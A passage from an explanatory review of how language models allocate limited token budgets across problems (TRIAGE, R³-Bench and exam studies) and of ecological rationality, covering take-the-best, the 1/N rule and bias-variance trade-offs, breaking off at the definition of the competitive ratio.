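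How they scored the equal split matters more than the exact count. They counted a problem as solved if any of 25 solo attempts at it had succeeded using no more than a sixth of the contest's budget, instead of running the models again with that smaller budget per problem. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, and all its attempts are short enough, at least one of 25 will succeed 93% of the time. The equal split therefore gets credit for many problems that the model would usually fail.

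### Plans made before the work starts

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) measured planning separately from solving. It tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, on mathematics, science, programming and a collection of expert-level questions. Each model first attempted every problem once, and the researchers recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. They then showed the model about 30 of these problems and gave it a budget of half the tokens it had used on them. The model had to list the problems it would attempt, in order, and allot tokens to each.

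The researchers scored each plan by looking up the recorded attempts. They compared it with an *oracle*, an imaginary planner that knows the records and takes the cheapest solved problems until the budget runs out, and with the average of 1,000 random orders. A plan's *triage efficiency* is

(plan − random) / (oracle − random),

so a plan no better than a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

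Suppose the records for four problems look like this, and the budget is 6,000 tokens:

| Problem | Tokens used | Solved? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | yes |
| B | 2,000 | yes |
| C | 3,000 | no |
| D | 6,000 | yes |

The oracle solves A and B, for a score of 2, and random orders average 1.25. A model plans to attempt B and then A, with 1,500 tokens for each. If the allocations are advisory, each problem takes as many tokens as before, the model solves both, and its efficiency is 1. If the allocations are enforced, B fails because it took 2,000 tokens. Only A counts, and the efficiency is (1 − 1.25)/(2 − 1.25) = −0.33.

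Enforcement made a similar difference to the real plans. Mean efficiency was 0.10 with advisory allocations and −0.60 with enforced ones. The plans fell 50% short of the oracle's score under the advisory rule and 88% short under the enforced one. In an analysis of one plan per pool, the models had given 80% of their chosen problems fewer tokens than the recorded attempt used, typically about a quarter as many. Dividing the budget equally among a model's chosen problems recovered 57% of the loss from enforcement.

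The enforced scores make the models look worse than they are. The prompt included a request to estimate the tokens needed to solve each problem, but no warning that the attempt would fail if the estimate was too low. Such a warning would probably have led to higher estimates. Enforcement also never applies to the random orders, so a negative score doesn't mean that random allocations would have done better.

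A recorded attempt may also have used more tokens than the model needed. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta asked GLM 5.1 to solve problems within its own token allocations, its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 10% to 61%, although it stayed within the allocation less than half the time. Some of the increase may be luck, because they compared one new attempt with one old one.

The advisory scores are better evidence about which problems a model chooses and in what order. On average they are only slightly better than random, but they vary widely. In programming, with one plan per pool, GLM 5.1 with extended reasoning had an efficiency of 0.93, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had −0.80. Extended reasoning generally made models more accurate but did not consistently improve their plans.

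### Effort follows the order of the questions

A model that plans badly in advance might still adjust as it works. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, let models plan and solve at the same time. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with the points shown for each question and one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The models could answer in any order, skip questions or return to them. Fan and colleagues tested two versions of DeepSeek-V4 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

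They then measured how much each model wrote about each question and calculated the rank correlation of that amount with position, holding difficulty constant, and with difficulty, holding position constant. A correlation of 1 would mean that the amount always rose as the other quantity rose, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that it was unrelated to the other quantity.

| Effort compared with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
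|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

Models put less effort into later questions, especially in long exams, and the number of points a question was worth made almost no difference. Working through an exam in order loses nothing if every question is worth the same and the model can't tell which are easy. Ignoring the points is harder to defend, because the model can read them without doing any work. If two questions look equally hard, the model should attempt a 15-point question before a 1-point one.

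Fan and colleagues also gave each model every question alone, with up to 40,960 tokens. They calculated each question's value by dividing its points by the tokens the model used, and set the value to zero if the answer was wrong. In ten-question exams with random points, the questions a model worked on overlapped 59% with an equal number of the highest-value questions, which is what chance would produce. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. About a third of the tokens went to questions the model had failed when given them alone.

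To test whether following the printed order lowered scores, the researchers gave the easiest questions the most points and changed only the order. Putting the hardest questions first cut the scores of the two DeepSeek-V4 models by 16 to 19 percentage points on average. The five smaller models showed no consistent loss. Some of them departed from the printed order, and the smallest scored badly in both orders.

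### How much of the gap is hindsight?

A model in a contest has to guess which problems it can solve and how much computation each will take, while the TRIAGE oracle uses the recorded results of solo attempts. Suppose a model faces ten problems that all take the same amount of computation, solves each one half the time, and has a budget for five. No plan can average more than 2.5 correct answers. The oracle averages about 4.4, because it picks problems on which the recorded attempts happened to succeed. Even the best possible plan would fall about 43% short of the oracle, and its efficiency would be zero because a random order also averages 2.5.

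Results on most real problems are less random than coin tosses. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta repeated the solo attempts, all three results for a problem agreed in 83% of cases. They differed in the other 17%, so luck accounts for some of the 50% that plans missed under the advisory rule, but the study doesn't show how much.

R³-Bench estimates each success rate from five attempts, which reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at each of the five budget levels, the highest of the five measured rates will average about 75%. When the total budget allows any of these levels, the reference score will therefore include about 0.75 correct answers for that problem, although the true average is 0.5. The reference would often beat even a model that divided its budget perfectly, so the size of the gaps is more informative than the count of 71 out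 of 72. Wang and colleagues could remove this bias by using some of the solo attempts to choose the reference allocation and the rest to score it.

Wang and colleagues' description of how they calculated the reference also conflicts with their results. By their description, the lowest level is 5% of natural use, so a budget of 20% covers at most four problems and the reference can't exceed 4. But they report a reference of 4.30 for Claude Opus 4.8 in mathematics without tools. Perhaps they counted the tokens each successful attempt used instead of the full level, which would raise the reference.

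For a comparison that doesn't rely on hindsight, Fan and colleagues reran the models on each question separately, with an equal share of the budget. With five questions, the models did an average of 2.6 percentage points better when they divided the budget themselves. With ten, the two methods did almost equally well. With twenty, all seven models did worse than under the equal split, by an average of 5 points. Separate prompts also prevent the questions from interfering with one another, so poor allocation may not explain the whole difference. But an equal split can be made without knowing anything about the questions, so a model that allocates well should be able to match it.

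Building the reference from a model's own record also gives a model with a weak record an easy standard. With tools and the tighter budget in programming, GPT-5.5 solved 1.92 problems against a reference of 2.00, a gap ratio of 4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 2.60 against a reference of 4.90, a ratio of 47%. GPT-5.5 scores far better on this ratio, although it solved fewer problems. It also had only two actions to DeepSeek's seven, because each model's budget depends on its natural use.

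Scaling the budget this way also hides waste. A model that writes ten times as much as it needs to gets a budget ten times as large, so padding everything equally doesn't change its gap ratio. In mathematics without tools, the tighter budget was 8,317 tokens for Qwen3.7-Max and 472 for Claude Opus 4.8, which Wang and colleagues ran with its extended reasoning switched off. Qwen had the better gap ratio, 4% compared with Claude's 12%, but Claude solved more problems, 3.78 compared with 3.54, with about an eighteenth of the budget. If an evaluator subtracted the same penalty per token from both scores, Claude would rank first however large the penalty was.

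In the setting with tools, the budget leaves out even more computation. A model can reason in text at any length without using up actions, and a script that tests a million cases counts the same as one that adds two numbers. These results are about how models ration commands, and commands may account for only a small part of the computation they use.

The gap ratio is therefore most useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model is wasting skills it already has. A customer choosing between models needs to compare them under a common budget or price.

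### Changing method within one problem

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tests whether models adapt their methods to a problem even when nobody limits or charges for their tokens. In its puzzle, exactly two of 3 to 16 switches determine whether a light comes on. The model gets the rule, for example that both switches must be on, and the results of several trials. It then has to identify the two switches.

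A model can check one pair of switches at a time against all the trials, or it can go through the trials one at a time and cross off every pair that a result rules out. With 16 switches there are 120 pairs. If eight switches are on and the light comes on, the "both on" rule leaves 28 possible pairs. The XOR rule, where exactly one of the two must be on, leaves 64, so elimination is much slower.

Hu and colleagues ran 3,000 of these puzzles on two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models, and used another language model to classify the method in each answer. As the number of switches grew, the models moved from checking pairs to elimination. On XOR puzzles, the DeepSeek models made this change less often, and the Qwen models hardly made it. Answers also got longer as the puzzles got bigger. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges when models have room to reason at length, even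 if their training includes no penalty for computation.

The XOR result is the researchers' best evidence, since the models used elimination less where it helps less. But the researchers didn't measure how accurate or how long the solutions would have been with the other method, so they can't show that the models' choices were resource-rational. They could have told the same model to solve the same puzzles both ways, then compared accuracy and length. Without that comparison, they can't rule out that the models just learned from their training text which method people use for which kind of puzzle.

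The statistical fit is also weak. The number of pairs and the number of trials together give a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 0 means they don't help predict the method and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Longer answers to bigger puzzles aren't evidence of a trade-off either, because a program that always checks every pair, without weighing costs, would do 20 times as many checks with 16 switches as with 4. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may write more because they struggle to keep track of intermediate results. The study shows that models change their method to suit the problem, but not that they balance benefit against cost.

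A model can adapt how much computation it spends on one problem and still divide computation badly among several. When it has only one problem, it can't use leftover tokens elsewhere, so it should continue as long as more work might help. In an exam, it could use those tokens to earn points on other questions. Suppose 1,000 more tokens would raise the chance of solving the current question from 60% to 70%, but would give the model a 50% chance of solving a question it hasn't started. If the questions are worth the same, the model should move on. To recognize this, it has to estimate how much computation would help on a question it isn't working on.

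The exam results fit this explanation. Models spent more effort on harder questions, as they would if they worked on each question until they had an answer, and less on later questions because fewer tokens were left. A model could produce either pattern without comparing questions. Working this way would succeed on the single-problem tests that developers commonly use, but do badly in a long exam.

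### Attempts to improve allocation

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to plan. Fan and colleagues told models that the questions differed in difficulty and instructed them to allocate their budget wisely. In 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on 54% of the questions, up from 40%. But the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so the models spread their effort more widely without directing it better towards the valuable questions.

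Wang and colleagues tested two fixed schedulers on three models, with tools and the tighter budget. The first made the model take one action on every problem before taking a second on any. The second added a limit on rechecking unchanged answers. At least one scheduler beat the model's own allocation in six of nine combinations of model and subject. The biggest gain was in programming, where the first scheduler raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 2.60 to 4.10. But in abstract puzzles, the same scheduler cut the score of Tencent's Hy-3 from 1.22 to 0.48.

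Both schedulers helped all three models in programming, but results in the other subjects were mixed. Wang and colleagues suggest that compiling and testing a program gives better feedback than a first look at a puzzle. The size of the budgets may be a simpler explanation. The models had seven or eight actions in programming, enough to try all six problems, but only two or three in the other subjects. The limit on rechecking applied only after the models had tried every problem once, so it could not take effect in those subjects. Differences between the two schedulers there probably come from chance or from the wording of the instructions.

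Replanning during the work can take a lot of computation. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta let three models revise their plans after each problem in two pools of competition mathematics. Two models improved, but the average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 7.5 to 6.0. On average, replanning used three times as many tokens as solving, and the researchers didn't deduct those tokens from the budget.

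*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) did count the computation used to decide what to do next. In its system, from Meta, a controller makes those decisions and separate workers carry them out. In each cycle, the controller updates a short summary of progress, proposes several next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and sends instructions to the workers. The controller's calls to the model count against the same budget as the workers' calls. The researchers compared this system with a simpler agent that had the same workers and budget but chose each action in one step.

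The controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, which covered four benchmarks and three models, with average gains of 3.6 to 4.2 points per benchmark. On ProgramBench, where agents reconstruct programs, GPT-5.5 scored 71.5% with the controller, 63.7% with the simpler agent and 58.0% with OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. These runs allowed 1,200 model calls. With small budgets the controller can do worse, because it uses up calls that the workers need. Dahal and colleagues point out that equal numbers of calls can use different numbers of tokens, so the controller's advantage could shrink or grow if they measured the budget in tokens. The controller manages many attempts at one task, whereas the models in the exams had to choose between tasks.

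Developers can also penalize thinking during training. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) first asked Meta's Llama 3.3, without further training, to plan at fixed intervals in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Planning at an intermediate interval worked better than planning before every move or never planning. They then taught a smaller Llama model to decide when to plan, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward that can subtract a penalty for each planning token. It learned faster than a model trained without plans, and reached the game's more complex goals more consistently. The penalty discourages the model from making a new plan when the plan would add less to the reward than its tokens subtract. But the penalty applies only within one game, so the model never has to decide whether those tokens would be more useful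 on another task.

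## Ecological rationality: simple rules that fit their environment

In Fan and colleagues' twenty-question exams, all seven language models did worse than when every question got an equal share of the tokens. Equal division is a *heuristic*, a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a heuristic can be more accurate than a complicated method, although many researchers regard heuristics as shortcuts that give up some accuracy to save effort. A heuristic is *ecologically rational* in an environment if it does well there because it fits the environment's structure. An evaluator who doesn't know the ideal decision can still judge an AI agent by comparing its results with those of simple rules in the environment where it will work.

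### Success instead of coherence

In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) writes that rationality is "not internal consistency, but rather functionality in the world". This applies outside small worlds, in situations where nobody can list every possible future state and consequence. In those situations, Gigerenzer would judge a way of deciding by its accuracy, speed and *frugality*, meaning how little information it needs.

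A sensible rule can produce inconsistent choices. Suppose a manager compares job candidates two at a time. If their experience differs by two years or more, the manager picks the more experienced one. Otherwise, the manager picks the one with the higher test score. Ann has no experience and a score of 90, Bea has one year and a score of 80, and Cal has two years and a score of 70. The manager prefers Ann to Bea, Bea to Cal, and Cal to Ann. These choices violate transitivity, but that doesn't show whether the rule picks good employees.

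Gigerenzer's case for dropping coherence as the test rests partly on a 2016 review with Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig, who looked for evidence that inconsistency harms people. In more than 100 studies of intransitive choices, they found nobody who kept losing money because of such choices. They also found more than 1,000 articles on *preference reversals*, in which people change their ranking of two options when the question changes form. Only four tested whether the reversals made people worse off, and both the reversals and the resulting losses largely disappeared once people got financial feedback.

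Four articles in a thousand is very little testing, and Gigerenzer accepts that a lack of evidence of harm isn't evidence that there is none. People also seldom face an opponent who can question them thousands of times to find and exploit an inconsistency, but a software agent could face one.

### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published the best-known heuristic of this kind, *take-the-best*, in 1996. An agent can use it to judge which of two options has more of something it can't observe directly, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The agent relies on *cues*, which in the simplest version are yes-or-no facts about each option. The heuristic has three parts:

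- *Search*: look up the cues in order of validity, starting with the most valid.
- *Stopping*: stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
- *Decision*: choose the option that this cue favours.

The *validity* of a cue is

v = C / (C + W),

where C is the number of pairs in a sample for which the cue favours the right option, and W is the number for which it favours the wrong one. Pairs on which the cue doesn't differ don't count.

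Suppose an agent has learned these validities from a sample of German cities, and has to say whether Dortmund or Wiesbaden is larger:

| Cue | Right | Wrong | Validity | Dortmund | Wiesbaden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | no | no |
| Football team has won the championship | 87 | 13 | 0.87 | yes | no |
| State capital | 77 | 23 | 0.77 | no | yes |

Neither city is the national capital, so the agent moves on to football. Dortmund has had a winning team and Wiesbaden hasn't, so the agent stops and answers "Dortmund", which is correct. It never finds out that Wiesbaden is a state capital. With the same rule, it would wrongly choose Wolfsburg over Wiesbaden, because Wolfsburg's team won the championship in 2009. Wiesbaden has about twice as many inhabitants.

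Under take-the-best, no number of less valid cues can reverse the decision. Whether this loses accuracy depends on the environment. A *linear model* multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results. If the right weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the last three add up to 7/8 and can't outweigh the first, so the linear model always agrees with take-the-best. If the right weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the second and third cues together can outweigh the first, so the two methods sometimes disagree.

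The methods also agree when one option is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. They can agree even when each option is better on some cues. Suppose option A has the first and third of three cues and option B has only the second. A's running total down the list is 1, 1, 2 and B's is 0, 1, 1. A is never behind, so a linear model that ranks the cues in the same order also chooses A.

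Özgür Şimşek examined 51 real datasets from fields such as biology, business and medicine. In half of them, at least one of these three conditions held for at least 90% of the pairs. So in many environments, take-the-best can ignore most of the cues and still usually give the same answer as a good linear model. This explains how it can do as well as the linear model, but not how it can do better.

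### How ignoring information can improve accuracy

Gigerenzer speaks of a *less-is-more effect* when one strategy uses only part of the information that another uses and still makes more accurate predictions. The explanation comes from statistics. If a strategy learns from a random sample, its expected squared error has three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

The *bias* is the distance between the truth and the strategy's average prediction over many possible samples. The *variance* measures how much the strategy's predictions change from sample to sample. The noise is the part of the outcome that no strategy could predict.

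Suppose an agent has to predict how long a certain kind of repair takes. The true average is 10 hours, and single repairs vary around it with a standard deviation of 6 hours. One strategy always predicts 8 hours. Its bias is −2 and its variance is 0, so its expected squared error, apart from the noise, is 4. Another strategy predicts the average of the n past repairs on record. It has no bias, but its variance is 36/n. With four past repairs, its error is 9, more than twice that of the fixed guess. The two strategies tie at nine repairs, and with 36 the error of the average falls to 1.

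The fixed guess does well on small samples only because 8 is close to 10. An agent that always predicted 2 hours would have an error of 64 and do worse than an agent that used the average of even a single repair. A simple rule therefore needs to suit its environment as well as being insensitive to chance variation in a small sample.

Take-the-best has low variance because the agent needs to learn only the order of the cues, not their weights or how strongly they are related to one another. In resource-rational analysis, an agent ignores information to save computation. But in the repair example, an agent with four past repairs on record would do better to ignore them than to average them, even if it had unlimited computation.

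### Take-the-best against regression

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested this in 1999 on 20 real environments, including the German cities and a set of house prices. They compared take-the-best with *multiple regression*, which finds the weights that make a linear model fit the known cases best. They also tested *Dawes's rule*, which counts the cues for and against each option, and *Minimalist*, which works like take-the-best but looks up the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, report the averages:

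| Strategy | Cues looked up per decision | Right on known cases | Right on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Dawes's rule | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the most accurate strategy on the cases it had learned from, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new ones. Take-the-best lost only four points, which made it three points more accurate than regression on the new cases. An evaluator who scored the strategies only on the cases they had learned from would have ranked regression first.

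The three-point lead is small. The difference in cues is larger, but the figure of 2.4 includes only the cues that take-the-best looks up while deciding. To order the cues, the agent first needs their values for every case in its sample. The heuristic therefore saves money if each new lookup is expensive, as with a medical test, but not if the main expense is collecting the sample.

The ranking also depends on how many cases the strategies learn from. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that, in the city task, take-the-best's advantage over more complicated methods is clearest when the sample is small. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed the house prices and found that take-the-best beat regression after 20 training cases but lost to it after 100.

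Ordinary regression is not a very strong benchmark by current standards. Gigerenzer cites later studies in which take-the-best matched or outperformed newer methods, including random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

### Dividing money equally

The economist Harry Markowitz worked out in 1952 how to divide money among risky investments for an investor who cares only about the average return and how much returns vary. His method requires estimates of each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how each pair of assets moves together. This adds up to 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The 1/N rule, which puts an equal share of the money into each of N assets, requires no estimates.

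DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the 1/N rule with 14 models on seven datasets. The models included Markowitz's and several refinements meant to reduce the effect of estimation errors. The researchers used three measures:

- the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return
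- the *certainty-equivalent return*, which is the guaranteed return the investor would accept in place of the risky one
- the amount of trading

None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures.

An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), shows how a small estimation error can make an optimal method produce a bad portfolio. Suppose two assets both have a true expected return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns move almost exactly together (a correlation of 0.99). The best division is half and half. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, Markowitz's formula allocates 635% of the investor's money to it. The investor would raise the extra 535% by *short selling* the second asset, which means borrowing it and selling it. The true expected return is still 8%, but the standard deviation rises from 20% to about 26%.

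With enough data, the optimal method beats 1/N. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that, for values typical of the American stock market, Markowitz's basic method needs about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns to do so with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors usually estimate the numbers from five or ten years of data. In simulations, the refined models also needed very long records. The optimal methods are more likely to beat 1/N when there are few assets, because there are fewer numbers to estimate, and when the best possible portfolio is much better than an equal one.

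DeMiguel and colleagues propose 1/N as a minimum standard for any more elaborate method, but do not recommend that people invest this way. Their seven datasets may be too few for a fair comparison. Li warns that choosing a small number of datasets can bias the result, and instead tests 1/N on many datasets against 13 rules that other researchers had claimed were better.

### Testing an agent against simple rules

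Gigerenzer has three requirements for research on heuristics: state each one precisely, test it against the best competitors, and score its predictions instead of how well it fits known data. An evaluator can turn these into a procedure for an AI agent:

1. Take a random sample of cases from the environment where the agent will work.
2. Before seeing any results, choose several simple rules and at least one good statistical model as competitors.
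3. Let the agent and the competitors learn from one part of the sample.
4. Score all of them on the rest, and record the information, time and computation each one used.

A retailer may want an agent to predict which customers will buy again. Experienced managers often simply assume that a customer who hasn't bought anything for nine months won't buy again. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim found in 2008 that this rule made more accurate predictions than a standard statistical model that used more of each customer's history. Any new agent's predictions should therefore be tested against the rule's.

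Suppose the retailer tests the agent and the nine-month rule on the same 600 customers, and the agent is right about 474 and the rule about 462. They disagree about 60 customers, and the agent is right about 36 of those. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen about 15% of the time, so the retailer should test them on more customers. Even if the agent really is more accurate, it may not be worth using. If a right prediction is worth $2 and the agent's computation costs 5 cents per customer, its 12 extra right predictions are worth $24, but its computation costs $30.

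The cases also have to be new to the underlying language model, whose training text probably included the populations of German cities. The retailer can use private records or purchases made after the model's training ended.

If the simple rule clearly wins, the retailer can use the rule or tell the agent to follow it. If the agent wins, the retailer knows only that the agent beats the rules it was tested against.

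### Trick questions

Many reasoning tests deliberately use questions on which a common shortcut fails. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave models 150 such puzzles in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*. In one, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40. A version of GPT-3 solved 5% of the puzzles and usually gave the tempting answer. People solved 38%, and ChatGPT with GPT-4 solved 96%.

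Hagendorff and colleagues point out that such puzzles create a "hostile" environment, designed to mislead. In most questions about shopping, subtracting one price from the total gives the right answer. If one shopping question in 1,000 is a trick, an agent that always subtracts would be right 99.9% of the time in a shop and never in a test made up only of trick questions. The test shows that the agent doesn't understand the problem, but it is a poor measure of how often a shopper would get a wrong answer.

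Hagendorff and colleagues also asked questions with a false assumption, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, when the church is in Barcelona. People often overlook such small slips in conversation, and the researchers ask whether a language model should do the same, though they note that false statements by language models are a serious problem. The better response depends on the user's purpose. Someone doing a quiz about architects may only want the name Gaudí, but someone planning a visit needs to know that the church isn't in Madrid.

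An agent's real environment can be hostile too. If an agent reads emails from strangers, some of the strangers may try to trick it into sending money. An evaluator should then include many such attempts in the test, and a rule that works well on ordinary emails may fail on them.

### Using a language model to generate realistic tasks

When an evaluator has no records of an environment, a language model may be able to generate realistic examples. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study people in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making*. They asked Anthropic's Claude 2 to suggest pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then to generate plausible numbers for them. This produced about 10,000 tasks in which a learner has to predict one quantity from another. They also generated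 tasks that involve sorting things into categories or choosing between two options. In the prediction tasks, about 75% of the relationships were straight lines, and most of those sloped upwards. Sixty real datasets showed similar patterns.

Jagadish and colleagues then trained neural networks on the tasks and called the result *Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference*, or ERMI. A trained network can adapt to a new task from a few examples, and its initial predictions are suited to the tasks it was trained on. They compared ERMI with people in 15 experiments. Like people, ERMI learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, with average squared errors of 0.53 and 0.93 respectively.

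For choices between two options, the environment determined which strategy the network learned. When the training tasks listed the cues in order of importance, the network relied mostly on one cue, much as take-the-best does. When all the cues counted in favour of an option, it gave them nearly equal weights, as in Dawes's rule. When neither condition held, it used unequal weights for several cues. Earlier research had found the same three patterns in people. Nobody programmed these strategies into the network, so the result supports Gigerenzer's claim that simple strategies can be good adaptations to an environment.

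ERMI also predicted individual choices well. In two experiments on choosing between options, it was the best of five models for an estimated 73% and 63% of participants. Its lead was much smaller in one of the category experiments, where it was best for 43% of participants and an older model was best for 41%.

These results show that ERMI resembles people, but they don't show that either makes good decisions. Scoring an agent on generated tasks requires more care. In two of the three types of choice task, the researchers' instructions determined the order or direction of the cues, so the tasks reflect those instructions as well as the world. The language model also supplied the "right" answers. A retailer could use a model to invent varied descriptions of customers, but would need real purchases to find out which predictions about what customers buy are correct.

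### Choosing the environment

A rule that is ecologically rational in one environment may be useless in another. At a shop that sells Christmas decorations, many loyal customers buy once a year, in December. The nine-month rule would wrongly classify all of them as lost every September. Suppose it correctly classifies 80% of ordinary customers and 20% of Christmas customers, while a thirteen-month rule correctly classifies 70% of both. The nine-month rule is then more accurate only if fewer than one customer in six is a Christmas customer.

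A retailer can measure the proportion for its own shop from purchase records, but using the rule can change the environment. If the retailer stops sending catalogues to customers who haven't bought anything for nine months, some will stop buying for that reason, and the rule will look more accurate than it is. The retailer can check for this by continuing to send catalogues to a random sample of these customers.

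*Two types of ecological rationality* (Dekker and Remic, 2018) argues that Gigerenzer and the economist Vernon Smith use "ecological rationality" to mean different things. Gigerenzer studies how well a person's strategy suits a task, while Smith studies whether a whole system of people, rules and customs produces good results. In Smith's experiments, participants had private limits on the prices at which they could buy or sell, and traded with one another. Smith examined whether market prices approached the level that economic theory predicts, not whether each participant chose well.

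When agents deal with other agents, their success can depend on the rules of the interaction. A crude bidding agent, for example, may do well in an auction whose rules prevent it from overpaying, and badly in open negotiation. An evaluator choosing a bidding agent should include the auction's rules in the environment and compare each agent's profits. An evaluator designing the auction should instead hold the agents fixed, vary the rules and compare the results for everyone.

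### Finding good rules can be intractable

An agent with many tasks needs a collection of heuristics and a way to choose among them, which Gigerenzer calls an *adaptive toolbox*. Finding a good one may be as hard as the calculations that heuristics are supposed to avoid. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2017), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, proved that the problem is NP-hard. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, extended the proof and defined the score of a toolbox as

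ecological rationality = situations in which it selects a satisfactory action / all situations.

In the model, each heuristic is a list of yes-or-no questions, and the first "yes" determines the action. Another list of the same kind determines which heuristic to use. With only ten possible events and ten actions, there are about 4.3 × 10⁴⁵ possible toolboxes.

The difficulty comes more from having to find a few cues that together cover many situations than from this number. It is like choosing sites for a few fire stations so that every district has one or is next to a district that has one. The fire station problem is called *dominating set* and is NP-hard, and the researchers prove that a fast method for finding toolboxes would also solve it.

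Rich and colleagues show that the search remains NP-hard even if a good toolbox is certain to exist or there are only two actions. It also remains NP-hard if the agent already has a good toolbox and the environment changes only one detail at a time.

This result, like Rich and colleagues' later argument about mental machinery, challenges explanations of how people came to decide well, not ecological rationality as a standard for judging decisions. They accept that people may have good toolboxes. Particular environments may still be easy, but anyone who relies on this has to explain why.

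An evaluator can still compare agents without finding the best toolbox, by giving each one the same 1,000 sampled situations and counting its satisfactory actions.

### Heuristics as strong assumptions

Parpart and colleagues dispute the usual explanation of less-is-more effects. They argue that ignoring information is never the best policy, and that heuristics outperform only methods that use the information badly. They use the Bayesian idea of a *prior*, which is what an agent assumes before it sees any data. An agent with a strong prior needs a lot of data to change its assumptions.

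They begin with *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights of a linear model to minimise

(sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights).

If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ corresponds to a stronger prior that the weights are small. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the agent already knows whether each cue counts for or against an option. They prove that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights shrink towards zero but also become equal relative to one another. Only relative weights matter in a choice between two options, so in the limit the agent just counts cues. With a different prior, the same kind of limit gives take-the-best.

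Heuristics and regression are therefore two ends of a range. When Parpart and colleagues tested the range between counting and regression on the 20 environments from 1999, a prior of intermediate strength did best in every one, whatever the size of the training sample. Regression also did better than counting when both were given the direction of each cue. This suggests that regression did poorly in the original contest partly because it got cue directions wrong on small samples.

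The repair example shows why a compromise can win. Suppose the agent takes a weighted average of the fixed guess of 8 hours and the average of past repairs. Its error, again leaving out the noise, is:

| Weight on past repairs | Error with 4 repairs | Error with 36 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (always 8 hours) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 25% | 2.81 | 2.31 |
| 50% | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 5.31 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 9.00 | 1.00 |

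With four repairs, ignoring the data is better than relying on it entirely, but giving it a weight of 25% is better than either. The agent has to choose the weight without knowing the true average, and if it chooses 75%, it does worse than the fixed guess. A defender of heuristics can therefore reply that a good compromise exists but may be hard to find from a small sample.

Whichever explanation is right, Parpart and colleagues' results are a good reason to also compare an agent with a method such as ridge regression. An agent that beats both a simple rule and an ordinary regression may still be making poor use of its data.

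### When success depends on facts the agent can't know

Most theories of ecological rationality are *externalist*, as Thorstad (2026) notes in *Ecological rationality without externalism*. This means that whether an agent is rational can depend on facts about its environment that it has no way of knowing. Two copies of an agent could have the same evidence and follow the same rule, yet only one would count as rational because their environments differ. Thorstad develops a version that avoids externalism and applies it to people in poverty traps, circumstances that make it hard to stop being poor.

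Someone choosing an agent can reasonably consider facts the agent didn't have. The Christmas shop should not use an agent that follows the nine-month rule, even if the agent could not have known better. But a developer who wants to improve the agent needs to know what it could have learned. If the shop's records show the same customers returning every December, the agent had the evidence to drop the rule and failed to use it. If the shop opened in January and didn't tell the agent what it sells, the agent may have made a reasonable choice, and the developer should give it better information before changing how it decides.

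## The competitive ratio: guarantees against the worst case

A new shop has no purchase records, so nobody can say how often each kind of customer will turn up. An evaluator can still judge an agent there by asking how much worse it could do than someone who knew the future. Computer scientists use this standard for *online problems*, in which an agent has to act on each part of the input before it sees the next. (The term has nothing to do with the internet.) The *offline optimum* is the lowest cost that someone who knew the whole input in advance could achieve. An agent's *competitive ratio* is the largest factor by which its cost can exceed the offline optimum:

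CR(A) = max over all inputs σ of cost(A, σ) / OPT(σ),

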